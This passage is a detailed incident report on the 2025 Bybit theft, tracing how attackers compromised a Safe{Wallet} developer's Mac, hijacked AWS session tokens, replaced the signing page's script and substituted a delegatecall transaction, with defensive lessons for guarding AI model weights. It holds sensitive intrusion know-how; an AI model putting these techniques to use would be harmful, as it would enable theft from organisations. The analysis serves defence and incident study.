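# The 2025 Bybit theft through a compromised Safe{Wallet} developer workstation, and what it implies for protecting AI model weights

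## What was stolen, from whom, and the terms needed to follow it

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange where customers buy, sell and store such currencies. Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, whose signing keys stay on devices with no internet connection. Its staff approved what they thought was a routine transfer to a "warm" wallet, which is online and easier to draw on. The transaction instead gave the attackers control of the cold wallet, which they emptied without stealing any keys. According to Crystal Intelligence (2025), a firm that traces cryptocurrency, the first movement was a payment of 90 USDT (tokens worth about a dollar each) at 14:15 UTC, most likely as a test. One minute later, 401,347 ether left the wallet, along with three kinds of ether-linked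 token. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft known at the time. A larger one, of more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance, followed in October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

Published values for the loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, although most sources agree on what the attackers took. FXStreet's *Crypto exchange Bybit hacked for $1.4 billion worth of ETH* (2025) reports the analytics firm Nansen's count of 401,347 ether (about $1.12 billion), 90,376 stETH ($253 million), 15,000 cmETH ($44 million) and 8,000 mETH ($23 million). The last three tokens represent ether deposited to help run the network, so their prices follow ether's closely. Nansen's figures add up to $1.44 billion, while Block Scholes' *Bybit ETH Hack* gives the same counts but a total of $1.46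 billion. Ether's price changes by the minute, and a difference of $40 per token across some 515,000 tokens shifts the total by about $20 million. Rounding widens the gap, since $1.44 billion becomes "$1.4 billion" in a headline and $1.46 billion becomes "$1.5 billion".

A few sources give different counts. Glassnode's *Bybit Hack Postmortem* lists 403,996 ether and 91,076 stETH, and a total of nearly $1.48 billion, but the extra tokens were worth only about $9 million at Nansen's prices. All the totals above are gross losses. They include 15,000 cmETH tokens, worth about $43 million according to Unlock Blockchain, which the team behind cmETH soon recovered in full. Any of these totals exceeds North Korea's takings for the whole of 2024, which Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* puts at $1.34 billion from 47 separate thefts.

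### The companies and their investigators

Bybit's staff approved transfers out of the cold wallet through Safe{Wallet} (the braces are part of the name), a web application made by Safe, a separate company whose team came from the older Ethereum firm Gnosis. One user composes a transaction in the application, the other approvers see it, and each approver passes it to a device that signs it. This report calls the application the "signing page."

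The attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop and used it to get into Safe's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. They then altered the signing page to deceive Bybit's staff specifically.

Bybit hired two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, and released their first findings on 26 February. Sygnia traced the cause to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's own (DL News, *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*). The page's script appeared to have changed on 19 February, two days before the theft, according to the findings (Richardson, 2025, *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*). Safe hired Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response arm, and published a preliminary report on 6 March (CryptoSlate, *Safe’s internal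 investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*).

Bybit was paying Sygnia and Verichains, and it had an obvious interest in a finding that the fault lay elsewhere. The finding is credible because Safe accepted its central point against its own interest. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), Safe confirmed that the attackers had worked through a compromised developer machine. The security researcher samczsun recalls in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat* that responders first thought the attackers had probably put malware on the computers of Bybit's own approvers, which would have fitted what they knew of North Korean methods. He writes that nobody had prepared for an attack on Safe itself.

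### The attribution to North Korea

On 26 February, five days after the theft, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) and called the activity TraderTraitor. Press accounts more often use the name Lazarus Group. The Wilson Center explains that "Lazarus" is an umbrella term for several teams within the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service, and that TraderTraitor is one of them. Mandiant calls the same group UNC4899.

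The FBI's notice does little to help an outsider check this account. In it, the bureau lists about fifty Ethereum addresses that held stolen funds and asks exchanges to block them, but does not explain how it identified the people behind them.

The evidence with the most public detail came from ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces funds on public blockchains. Less than five hours after the theft began, he submitted an analysis to Arkham, an analytics company that had offered a bounty for identifying the attackers. Arkham's *Bybit $1 Billion Hack Bounty Solved by ZachXBT* (2025) says the analysis covered test transactions made before the theft, the wallets connected with them, and the timing of transfers. Arkham called this definitive proof. DL News wrote that North Korean hackers had "likely" carried out the theft, and that ZachXBT and a collaborator had tied it to an earlier theft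 from the exchange Phemex. The more cautious wording seems right, because tracing can show that the same people handled the money from both thefts, but it points to North Korea only if the earlier theft was correctly attributed. Some later sources that name Lazarus also add no independent confirmation. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), a study for the security firm NCC Group, bases its attribution on ZachXBT's work.

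Mandiant's agreement is stronger evidence, because its staff investigated the intrusion at Safe and did not have to rely only on the movement of coins. Mandiant confirmed the FBI's attribution in its preliminary report, according to CryptoNewz's *Safe Wallet Reveals Bybit Hack Details, and Calls for Community Action*. WorldECR (2025) reported that in October 2025 a sanctions-monitoring team from the United States and ten allied countries also attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had sued North Korea, and that a US federal court had found it likely to succeed when the court froze some of the stolen assets. That finding is provisional and is not a judgment after trial. Still, no other account of who did it has comparable support, and the attribution is reasonably secure even though most of the government's evidence is not public.

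### Keys, signatures and wallets

Ether is recorded on the Ethereum blockchain, not stored in a wallet. The blockchain is a public ledger, with matching copies kept by thousands of computers. Owning ether means being able to change a particular entry in that ledger, which requires a private key, a long secret number. To move funds, the owner's software or device combines the key with the transaction data to compute another number, called a signature. Anyone can check that the signature fits both the data and a public number derived from the key. Nobody can feasibly compute the signature without the key, and if a single digit of the transaction changes, the signature no longer fits. A valid signature is therefore very strong evidence that someone applied the key to exactly this data, but it doesn't show what that person believed the data to be.

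Anyone who copies a private key can spend the money it controls. Owners of large sums therefore keep their keys on hardware wallets, small devices that hold a key, show on their own screens what they are about to sign, and send the connected computer only the signature. A cold wallet keeps all its keys offline in this way. A hot wallet keeps its keys on internet-connected machines so that it can pay customers quickly. Bybit's warm wallet was a middle ground between the two.

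Only the keys to a cold wallet are kept offline. The ether is an entry in the public ledger, and anyone can move it by sending the network a transaction with the right signatures.

Bybit's cold wallet was also a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that has its own address and balance and runs as written whenever someone sends it a valid transaction. It was a multisignature wallet, which moves funds only after a set number of signers from a fixed list have signed the same transaction. At Bybit that number was at least three, according to Rivas and colleagues, who also describe the signing process. One signer composes a transaction on the signing page and signs it to propose it. Safe's server stores the proposal, and the page shows it to the other signers, who add their signatures. Once there are enough, anyone can send the transaction to the network, where the contract checks the signatures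 and carries out the instruction.

The rule exists so that one stolen key or one dishonest employee is not enough to move the money. But the contract cannot check whether three honest people understood what they were signing.

It is hard for signers to understand what they are approving, because a transaction in a Safe wallet can do much more than pay ether to an address. It has fields for the destination and amount, a data field that can hold instructions for another contract, a field for the type of operation, and several more for fees and ordering. The signature covers all of these through a transaction hash, a short fingerprint that the software computes from every field and that changes if any field changes. Signers can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same transaction. But a hash is a string of 64 letters and digits that doesn't show where the money is going, and few people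 other than specialists can read the data field. Approving a transaction on a hardware wallet without being able to read it, or without checking it, is called blind signing. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analytics firm Chainalysis says Bybit's signers did this.

### An online page between the signers and their keys

The signing page worked much like any other web application. Safe stored the page's files in a cloud storage "bucket", which is roughly a folder on Amazon's servers. One file contained the page's JavaScript, the code that a browser downloads and runs to make a page work. This code fetched the details of a transaction, displayed them, and passed data to the hardware wallet for signature. Someone who could replace that file could make the page display one transaction and send the hardware wallet another, without altering the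 blockchain, the contract, or the devices that held the keys.

Write access to the bucket required a login to Safe's AWS account. Safe protected that login with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. After a successful login, the service issues a session token, a temporary credential that the user's software presents with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who holds the token can use it until it expires. The attackers compromised the developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens, which let them bypass the second factor, according to a statement from Safe in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Safe added that the developer was one of very few staff with this higher level of access.

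Bybit's keys were offline, but an online page run by another company composed the transactions those keys signed and displayed them to the people who approved them. The day after the theft, Arkham (2025) called the loss of a cold wallet particularly alarming, since such wallets stay offline to avoid online threats, and took it to imply a severe breach of operational security. In a sense there was one, but it was in a part of the process that had always been online. The signers were also less independent of one another than the three-signature rule suggests. Sygnia found the altered code on every machine that Bybit had used to start and sign the transaction, according to The Block. A second and a third signer add little protection against a false display if they see the same one as the first.

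Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent. To protect the weights, a developer can require two or more people to approve any sensitive operation on them and can keep the machines that hold them off outside networks. The theft is relevant to AI because Bybit relied on closely similar measures. For an AI developer, the equivalent of Safe's page is the software that prepares a request and displays it to the approvers, or carries code and data into the isolated system, along with the accounts of everyone who can change that software.

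## From a developer's laptop to Safe's cloud account

The attackers took fifteen days to get from a developer's laptop to the live signing page, and Bybit's staff used the altered page two days later. Most of what is publicly known about those days comes from Safe's statement of 6 March 2025, which included Mandiant's preliminary findings, and Sygnia's *Bybit – What We Know So Far* (2025), published on 16 March. Two trade press articles, Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* and GBHackers' *Bybit Hack* (2025), summarise Sygnia's account. Researchers at Elastic, a security-software company, later rebuilt the intrusion in a laboratory for *Bit ByBit* and listed the points where they had to guess.

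| Date in 2025 | What the attackers did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Registered an internet domain called "getstockprice" | Safe's statement, in The Hacker News |
| 4 February | Took control of a Safe developer's Mac through a project the developer had downloaded | Safe and Sygnia agree |
| 5 February | Entered Safe's AWS account with the developer's session tokens | Sygnia, in GBHackers |
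| Probably 5 February | Tried to register an authentication device of their own, and failed | Safe reported the attempt; Elastic supplies the date |
| 5 to 17 February | Explored the account | Sygnia gives the dates, in Cyber Security News; the activity is Elastic's inference |
| 17 February | Exchanged traffic between Safe's AWS account and a server they controlled | Elastic, which calls it confirmed |
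| 19 February | Replaced a script on the signing page | Archived copies of the file from that day |

Some press accounts get the order of events wrong. C# Corner's *SafeWallet Published Bybit Hack Report* says the attackers failed several times to register an authentication device before they infected the developer's Mac. Sygnia's dates rule this out, since they show the laptop was compromised a day before the attackers first used AWS, and Safe gave the same date for the laptop. The mistake is easy to make because CryptoSlate's summary of Safe's findings puts the failed registration before the malware that hijacked the tokens, but that malware was running on a laptop the attackers already controlled.

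Safe and Sygnia both traced the infection to the downloaded project, although a few blogs blame a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript components. The blogs' claim may come from the group's earlier methods, which included npm packages according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### The stock-market project

The victim, whom Safe called "Developer1", downloaded a project named "MC-Based-Stock-Invest-Simulator-main". It came packaged for Docker, which runs a program inside a "container" holding everything the program needs. The project contacted a domain that the attackers had registered two days earlier.

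The reason the developer downloaded the project is still not public. The Block reported that when Safe first admitted a developer's machine was involved, Changpeng Zhao, the former head of Binance, asked whether the cause was social engineering or a virus. Safe later named the project but said only that social engineering was likely. Mandiant pointed to a September 2024 case in which the group used Telegram to persuade an exchange's developer to help fix a faulty Docker project.

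Unit 42, which calls the group Slow Pisces, describes a different approach. The attackers posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and sent developers a harmless PDF with a job description. Those who applied received a question sheet with a link to a programming test on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The attackers had adapted these tests from real open-source projects that displayed share prices, football statistics or the weather.

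To do the test, the applicant had to run the project, which then fetched data from several websites. The attackers ran one of these sites, and the rest were genuine. The attackers' site returned ordinary data to most visitors and a malicious reply only to chosen targets, whom the attackers probably selected by internet address, location and time. A colleague who ran the same project on another machine would probably have seen nothing wrong. Reading the code would have helped only an expert, because the project passed the reply to a standard data-reading function that, in its unsafe form, also runs commands hidden in the data. The malware then erased its own file and kept running in memory. One component collected saved passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and the configuration files of cloud services, including AWS.

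Unit 42 lists "getstockprice" among this campaign's servers and observed it from 3 to 20 February. This links the project on the Safe developer's laptop to the same campaign, but it doesn't establish that a LinkedIn message or job application was involved. Safe reports that the attackers deleted their malware and cleared the laptop's command history, so it is also unclear whether the same malware ran there.

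The most useful defence at this step is to keep outside code off any machine that can change the production system, which serves real users. Unit 42 considers strict separation of corporate and personal devices the most effective protection. That works if a developer takes a coding test at home, but if the request looks like work, such as a plea to debug a partner's program, the developer will reasonably open it on the work laptop. A company can cover both cases by giving its administrators a second machine that they use only to manage the cloud account and never to run downloaded projects. The company has to buy the extra computers, and switching between machines is a nuisance that people in a hurry will be tempted to skip. The burden would have been small for Safe, which says very few of its staff had this level of access.

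Monitoring software on the laptop is a weaker substitute. Elastic's researchers tested a container version of such a project and noted that security tools using Apple's interface cannot monitor activity inside a container. The tools detect only that Docker has opened a credentials file, which can look like normal development work.

### Why multi-factor login did not help

AWS issued the session token after the developer had passed multi-factor authentication, so the attackers who stole it didn't have to pass that check themselves. Elastic suspects that the token was stored in a standard settings folder or in the developer's environment variables, where AWS's tools look for it. Malware running under the developer's user account can read both.

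Safe made its staff repeat the check every 12 hours. Red Canary, a security company, gives 12 hours as the default life of such tokens and 36 as the maximum. A single stolen token would have expired within half a day, yet the attackers were still active two weeks later. Most likely they kept collecting new ones, since the malware could copy a token each time the developer logged in. By 17 February they may also have had a second way in, because traffic recorded that day suggests they were running their own program inside the AWS account.

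Safe said that the attackers timed their actions to the developer's schedule to avoid notice. That was probably one reason, but they may also have had little choice, because a token stayed valid for only some hours after each login.

Shorter sessions alone would therefore have achieved little, because a thief with lasting control of the laptop can copy each new token. Elastic recommends sessions of an hour or less, which limit what a thief can do with one copied token but require the developer to log in perhaps eight times in a working day instead of once.

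Binding the token to the device is a better defense. The laptop's hardware holds a secret that software cannot copy, and each session requires both the secret and the token, so a copied token does not work on another machine. Google Cloud, citing this group's thefts of session cookies (a browser's version of the token), is adding device-bound credentials to its login process. Binding would have forced the attackers to send their requests through the developer's laptop, which Safe could monitor, rather than from their own computers. It would not have locked them out, because malware on the laptop could still send requests. The drawback is that every tool the developers use has to support binding. A cruder version accepts requests only from the company's network, so staff who work elsewhere must first connect to that network.

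One control stopped the attackers from registering their own authentication device, which would have let them open new sessions without the laptop. Elastic's researchers first attribute the failure to a general AWS limit on temporary tokens, but later write that a token issued after a second factor should not be subject to that limit. Their own attempt in the laboratory also failed, and they could not explain why.

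Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) offers a better clue. It describes an intrusion by the same group into an unnamed organisation's AWS account. The organisation required a code from an existing device before anyone could enrol a new one. The attackers then apparently used session cookies instead, and later replaced JavaScript files in the victim's storage. The intrusion closely resembles the one at Safe, but Google put the loss at several million dollars, so the victim may well have been different. Google also says multi-factor login delayed the group several times, even when it had valid credentials.

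If Safe had the same rule, the attackers failed at the one action that required a fresh code. They could apparently overwrite the live page without one. Safe could have required a fresh code for that too, but releases would have been less convenient. Nobody is present to type a code during an automated release, so it would need its own identity and safeguards.

### Two weeks inside the account

The two summaries of Sygnia's report differ on how long the attackers stayed in AWS. Cyber Security News gives 5 to 17 February, and GBHackers 5 to 21 February. The longer range fits the events better, since the attackers replaced the page's script on the 19th and removed their code on the 21st. What they did for most of that time is not public. Elastic lists their cloud commands, their tools and the developer's exact permissions as unknown.

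Elastic filled these gaps with plausible guesses in a laboratory exercise. The researchers created a developer account with deliberately broad permissions, put a simple payment page in a storage bucket, and infected a Mac with malware that Unit 42 had recovered from the wider campaign. They then used a session token on a second computer to download the page's files and upload a version that changed the payment's recipient. The exercise shows that the route works if the developer can write to the bucket, but not whether the Safe developer had that right from the start or the attackers had to obtain it. Elastic also contradicts itself about the real intrusion, writing in one place that the attackers probably listed the account's access roles and in another that they did not.

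The attackers disguised their activity by working during the developer's hours and connecting through ExpressVPN, a commercial service that hides a user's internet address and has many innocent customers. But software that sends requests to AWS also sends a label identifying itself, and theirs contained the word "kali". Kali Linux is an operating system used to test security by attempting break-ins, and the developer worked on a Mac. Mandiant found three more domains linked to the group in Safe's AWS network logs and on the laptop, according to CryptoSlate.

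Any of these traces could have set off an alarm. Elastic wrote rules that fire when one token is used from several internet addresses in a short time, when a temporary token tries to register an authentication device, and when Kali's label appears. Elastic sells the software that runs such rules, and it tested them on an attack it had staged, but Safe's investigators did find the Kali label and the failed registration in the real attack. The registration attempt was probably the best warning, because staff have little reason to enrol a device that way, and on Elastic's timeline it came two weeks before anyone altered the page.

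Alarms of this kind are easier to install than to operate. The address rule would raise a false alarm whenever a developer travelled or switched on a VPN, and someone must have the time to investigate each alert and the authority to suspend a trusted colleague's access on suspicion. Safe seems to have had no working alarm for this intrusion. The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) recalled in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* that on the evening of the theft Safe said it had detected no unauthorised access in its logs. He pointed out that this could be literally true even if Safe had failed to detect a break-in.

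### Replacing the live page

On 19 February the attackers replaced one of the page's script files with a version that altered Bybit's transactions. According to MEXC, another exchange, Bybit's investigators found two copies of the page's code from that day, the first legitimate and the second malicious. Elastic reports that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, saved the malicious copy. The archive therefore recorded the change on the day it happened, but the altered file stayed live for two days.

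According to CryptoSlate, Safe limited privileged access to a few developers, separated source code from infrastructure management, and required several peer reviews before a change went live. But reviewers see only changes that pass through the release process, and the attackers apparently wrote directly to the storage bucket. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which promotes Safe's software, published a statement from the Safe team that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the page's source code. This is consistent with a direct change to the bucket, which would alter the file users received but not the source code.

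The strongest remedy would have been to let only an automated release system write to the live page, after the required reviews. Elastic recommends this, and it would have prevented the developer's stolen session from changing the page, whatever had happened on the laptop. The drawback is that if the release system fails while the live page has a dangerous bug, nobody can repair the page by hand. The company therefore needs an emergency procedure that requires two people, since otherwise a single stolen session could again be used to change the page.

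It also makes the release system the thing to attack, and Khan thought Safe's was badly protected. He read the public configuration of Safe's release process on GitHub and concluded that any one developer's GitHub credentials could be enough to put malicious code into a release. As of 26 February, Safe used the same AWS role (a set of permissions) to upload test versions and production releases, so code that ran during a test could reach the storage area where Safe prepared its releases. Release builds also reused cached files from earlier builds, so an attacker who planted a file in that cache could change the finished page without changing the source code that colleagues had reviewed.

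Khan reported no evidence that the theft involved GitHub, and he acknowledged that Safe might have further checks between the preparation area and the live page. His critique therefore does not explain the theft, but it casts doubt on how far peer review protected Safe's releases. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) includes a chapter on a breach that did exploit the trust between a release system and a cloud account. According to Fixed Intel's summary, the attacker stole a developer's GitHub token and used it to create a new administrator in the victim's cloud account.

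Khan's main proposal was a separate role for production releases, usable only after a second person approves. He would also split each release into two stages. The first builds and signs the page's files, and the second checks the signature and publishes those exact files. Releases would be slower without cached files, and each would need a second developer to be available.

Safe began signing its builds on 26 February, which Khan called a step in the right direction. But a signature helps only if something checks it, and an intruder who writes directly to the bucket skips the stage where that would happen. Elastic suggests putting a fingerprint of each script in the page that loads it, so that the browser refuses a script that does not match. Elastic is too confident in claiming that this would have stopped the attack, because someone who can replace the script can probably also edit the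 page that holds its fingerprint.

An alert on changed files would have been cheaper and harder to evade. A program outside Safe's AWS account could have downloaded the live page every few minutes and compared it with the latest approved build. Staff would have had to update the reference copy at every release to avoid false alarms. The malicious code acted only on Bybit's transactions, but the public archive had received it too, so the check need not have run on Bybit's machines. It would not have prevented the change, but it would have given Safe most of two days to react.

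After the theft, Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced every credential and brought the page back in stages. *Safe Confirms Full Infrastructure Reset After February Bybit Hack* (Murithi, 2025) also reports stricter firewall rules, more threat detection and temporary limits on outside access to the service that handles proposed transactions. Safe deleted all queued transactions and temporarily switched off its built-in support for hardware wallets, so users had to connect them through other software. These measures remove an intruder and whatever the intruder left behind. Whether someone could use another stolen credential to alter the page depends on who may change the live files and how releases get there. When Khan reviewed the process on 26 February, test and production uploads still shared one role.

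## How the signing page was altered and the wallet handed over

On 19 February, the attackers put a script on the signing page that was Safe's own code with a few lines added where the page passes a transaction to the hardware wallet. Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* puts the change at 15:29:25 UTC. Hacken, which audits Bybit's reserves, gives a last-modified time 18 seconds later in its *Bybit Hack Investigation*, perhaps because the attackers replaced more than one file.

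The attackers had rehearsed first. On 18 February they placed two contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, according to the security firm CertiK. Hacken found that they also created three test wallets of the kind Bybit used and ran the same sequence of operations on them, the last time about half an hour before they changed the page.

### What the added code did

Rivas and colleagues print the added code, which ran whenever a user was about to sign. The code checked the address of the wallet that the transaction would spend from against a list of two addresses. One was Bybit's cold wallet. According to The Block, Sygnia could not identify the other in its interim report but thought it probably belonged to the attackers. Hacken matched it to one of the test wallets. The attackers could therefore test the altered page on the live site before Bybit used it, and they presumably did.

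If the transaction came from a listed wallet and was of the ordinary type, the code took four steps:

1. It saved a copy of the transaction that the user had composed.
2. It overwrote five fields with values that the attackers had written into the script in advance.
3. It sent the result to the hardware wallet for signature.
4. After the signer approved, it put the saved copy back in the page's memory and attached the new signature to it.

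The page then continued with the intended transfer, which now had a signature for a different transaction. If the signer cancelled or the device reported an error, the code also restored the saved copy and passed the error on. A failed attempt would have looked like an ordinary failure, and the next attempt would have triggered the substitution again.

Rivas and colleagues write that the code first checked whether the signer was one of Bybit's authorised signers, but the code they print works differently. It contains a list of two signer addresses, and a match only makes the page reload. The substitution depends on the wallet's address alone. The reason for the reload is unclear. It would interrupt an attempt to sign, so one guess is that the attackers wanted to keep two particular people from signing.

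Because the wallet's address was the trigger, the code worked for whichever signers Bybit used. Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack* says that Bybit had six signers and needed signatures from any three. The code also ignored the amount and the recipient, so the attackers could wait for Bybit's next transfer without knowing what it would be.

The fixed values also let the attackers combine the signatures that Bybit's three signers made on separate computers. The contract accepts three signatures only if all of them are valid for the same transaction hash. The script gave every signer identical replacement values and left the remaining fields unchanged, including the sequence number that Safe assigns to each transaction, so all three signers approved the same substituted transaction.

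Bybit's staff began the transfer, and the script altered it automatically. The printed lines of code contain nothing that could start a transaction. Some accounts give the attackers a more active part at this stage than the code supports. Fortune (2025) writes that hackers swapped in a new command at the last moment, and Elastic writes that North Korea initiated the fraudulent transaction.

### The ordinary transfer and its replacement

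The table below compares the substituted transaction with two ordinary transfers. The first is an illustrative sample that Rivas and colleagues use to show the format of a request. The second is a real transfer of 3 February, which de Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines (2025) describe field by field in *The Bybit/Safe Hack*. They write for Dfns, which sells a competing wallet service, but anyone can check the transfer's values on the public ledger. The last field in the table limits how much "gas", Ethereum's unit of computing work, the wallet may use for the instruction.

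| Field | Sample transfer (illustrative) | Real transfer, 3 February | Substituted transaction, 21 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet (0xf89d…aA40) | The same Bybit wallet | The attackers' contract (0x9622…7242) |
| Value | 60,000 ether | 30,000 ether | 0 |
| Data | Empty | Empty | An instruction named "transfer", with the address 0xbDd0…9516 and the amount 0 |
| Operation type | 0 (ordinary call) | 0 (ordinary call) | 1 (delegatecall) |
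| Gas limit | 45,745 | 45,745 | 45,746 |

The amount that Bybit meant to move on 21 February is uncertain. De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines give 30,000 ether. The Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias, reporting a livestream by Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, gives about 13,000. The intended transfer never took place, so the blockchain has no record of it. The 13,000 figure is better supported because Zhou was one of the signers. The 30,000 figure may repeat the size of the transfer on 3 February.

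Changing the operation type from 0 to 1 gave the attackers' code power over the wallet's storage and funds. A 1 makes the wallet perform a delegatecall, which runs another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own. With a 0, the wallet would have sent an instruction to the attackers' contract, which would have run its code on its own storage. That contract would have changed a number in its own records, and Bybit would have lost nothing.

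### What appeared in the browser

Zhou wrote on X that "all the signers saw the musked UI which showed the correct address" (quoted in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*). By "musked UI" he meant a masked user interface. Bybit gave the same account in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). The company had an interest in saying this, but Sygnia's findings support it. Sygnia later found the altered script on all the signing machines, and that script would have left the intended transfer on the screen.

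The first signer's page displayed the intended transfer because the signer had just composed it there. The other signers' view depended on the proposal stored on Safe's server. The altered page sent the server the details of the intended transfer with a signature that was valid only for the substituted transaction. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe had added a check for this mismatch since the theft, and confirmed that the server now rejects such proposals. They concluded that the server had probably accepted the mismatch in February.

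On that reading, the second and third signers' pages received the genuine details and displayed them correctly. The altered code substituted the transaction again on each computer only after the signer had read the details and chosen to sign. This is an inference from the code, since the server's records for Bybit's wallet are no longer public. If the server had stored the substituted transaction, the attackers would also have had to falsify the display, which they could have done because they controlled the page.

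De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines trace the weakness to Safe's practice of building the exact transaction in the user's browser. In their preferred design, the user states an intention in words, and a server run by the wallet company checks it against fixed rules and builds the transaction. An altered script in the browser could not then have inserted a delegatecall. But their design moves the keys to the wallet company's systems, so a customer would depend even more on that company's security.

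### Ben Zhou's account of signing

Bybit topped up its online wallet from the cold wallet every two or three weeks, whenever the balance reached a set level, according to CriptoNoticias. The transfer that night needed approval from Zhou and two other executives. Zhou signed last, and described signing in a livestream about two hours after the theft. He was at home in Singapore finishing some work, according to *A $1.5 billion hack*, an Oman Observer reprint of a New York Times article based on an interview with him.

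According to Cyfrin, he checked that the web address was Safe's and that the page showed the right destination. He then turned to his Ledger hardware wallet, which showed a block of code that did not make clear where the money was going. CriptoNoticias reports that he looked at the code, but not in full detail. Cyfrin quotes him as saying he "didn't check fully", while CertiK reports that he did not verify the data on the device at all. Half an hour after he signed, Bybit's chief financial officer called to say that all the ether was gone.

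Zhou's account is more credible because he admitted his own lapse within hours, before investigators had published any finding about Safe. He later told the New York Times that he had "a lot of regrets" and should have paid more attention to this area. But his account covers only his own device. Andrew Fierman's remark in Communications of the ACM that Bybit's signers signed blindly does not describe what each of them saw.

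It is also unclear how much Zhou would have learned by looking more carefully. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits blockchain software, suggests that the signers probably saw labelled fields that differed only slightly from the usual ones. Zhou's "block of code" sounds more like raw data or a hash. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the display on MetaMask, a browser wallet, and on the Trezor Model T, a hardware wallet from another manufacturer. Both can show the separate fields, but Zhou signed with a Ledger. His description is the only first-hand evidence, and if it is accurate, he was blind signing however closely he studied the screen.

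### Structured signing and its limits

Ethereum developers had already written a standard, EIP-712 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 712), to reduce blind signing. It sets out how to sign structured data. An application that follows the standard sends the wallet the data to be signed and a description of each field. The wallet can then show labelled lines, such as the recipient, the value and the operation type, instead of one long string of characters.

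Safe uses this standard. Bybit's signers signed a structured message containing an instruction for the wallet, rather than signing an Ethereum transaction directly, as Rivas and colleagues explain. A hardware wallet that supported the standard could therefore have shown the real fields of the substituted transaction on its own screen, which the attackers did not control, whatever the browser displayed. Rivas and colleagues think such a device can protect signers even when an attacker has complete control of their laptops, provided the signers read and understand what it shows.

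The difficulty is the data field. EIP-712 labels it, but its contents are a second instruction, addressed to a different contract and encoded in that contract's format. The standard does not specify how to translate such a nested instruction. To put it into words, the wallet would have to detect that the recipient and data fields together make up a call to another contract, and it would need information about what that contract's functions do. Hardware wallets mostly lack this information, according to Trail of Bits. Ledger offers add-on apps that supply it for particular services, but fewer than 200 existed in June 2025, and many of those were simple wallets.

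Translating the data field would not have been enough, because the attackers had disguised the instruction. Ethereum identifies a function by four bytes computed from its name and the types of its inputs. The attackers named their function "transfer" and gave it the same inputs as the transfer function in ordinary Ethereum tokens, an address and an amount, so it had the same four bytes, although its code had nothing to do with tokens. Software that recognised those bytes would have reported a transfer of zero tokens to 0xbDd0…9516. Cyfrin points out that Etherscan, a website for reading the blockchain, can make this mistake. CertiK thinks the attackers chose the name because an instruction to "upgrade" the wallet might have aroused suspicion.

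Three other fields could be read without decoding. On a device that displayed them, a signer would have seen an unfamiliar recipient, a value of zero and an operation type of 1. The zero was probably the easiest to notice, since anyone can understand it and Bybit meant to send thousands of ether. But a signer has to know which field to check, and the value field is normally zero when a wallet sends tokens instead of ether, because the amount is then in the data field.

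Bybit's staff had also approved a delegatecall (operation type 1) before. On 14 January 2025 they used one for a legitimate transfer of mETH, one of the ether-linked tokens in the same wallet. Rivas and colleagues say that a signer could have mistaken the February transaction for another of this kind, since both looked like token transfers. But the February transfer was supposed to be plain ether, so its data field should have been empty and its operation type 0. Cyfrin advises signers to treat a delegatecall with "extreme suspicion" unless they are carrying out an administrative task they understand, but that advice is harder to follow for people who approved one without harm five weeks earlier.

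### How the attackers took over the wallet

After Zhou signed, the substituted transaction had three valid signatures. If the server stored them as Rivas and colleagues suppose, it filed them with the details of the intended transfer, and the contract would have rejected that combination because the signatures did not match those details. Someone had to recombine the signatures with the substituted fields. The attackers had written those fields, and anyone could read the signatures on Safe's server and submit the completed transaction.

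De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines write that Safe's system sent the finished transaction to the network. Rivas and colleagues say the attackers sent it themselves, and CertiK lists the sending address as the attackers'. That account also better explains the mismatched records. Coinspeaker reports that the transaction triggered the theft at 14:13:35 UTC.

A Safe wallet's money is held by a "proxy", a contract with very little code of its own. Like every Ethereum contract, the proxy has storage divided into numbered slots. Slot 0 holds the address of another contract, which contains the wallet's working code. When an instruction arrives, the proxy looks up that address and runs the code there by delegatecall. This lets many wallets share one copy of Safe's code while each keeps its own money and list of signers.

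A Safe wallet therefore uses delegatecall for everything it does. This is harmless as long as slot 0 contains the address of Safe's code. But the signers can also direct a delegatecall at any contract they choose, which is dangerous because that contract's code can then change anything in the wallet's storage, including slot 0.

The substituted transaction used this feature. The proxy passed it to Safe's code, which checked the signatures and found them valid. Because the operation type was 1, Safe's code ran the "transfer" function of the attackers' contract by delegatecall. The function wrote the address it received into the first variable in storage and ignored the amount.

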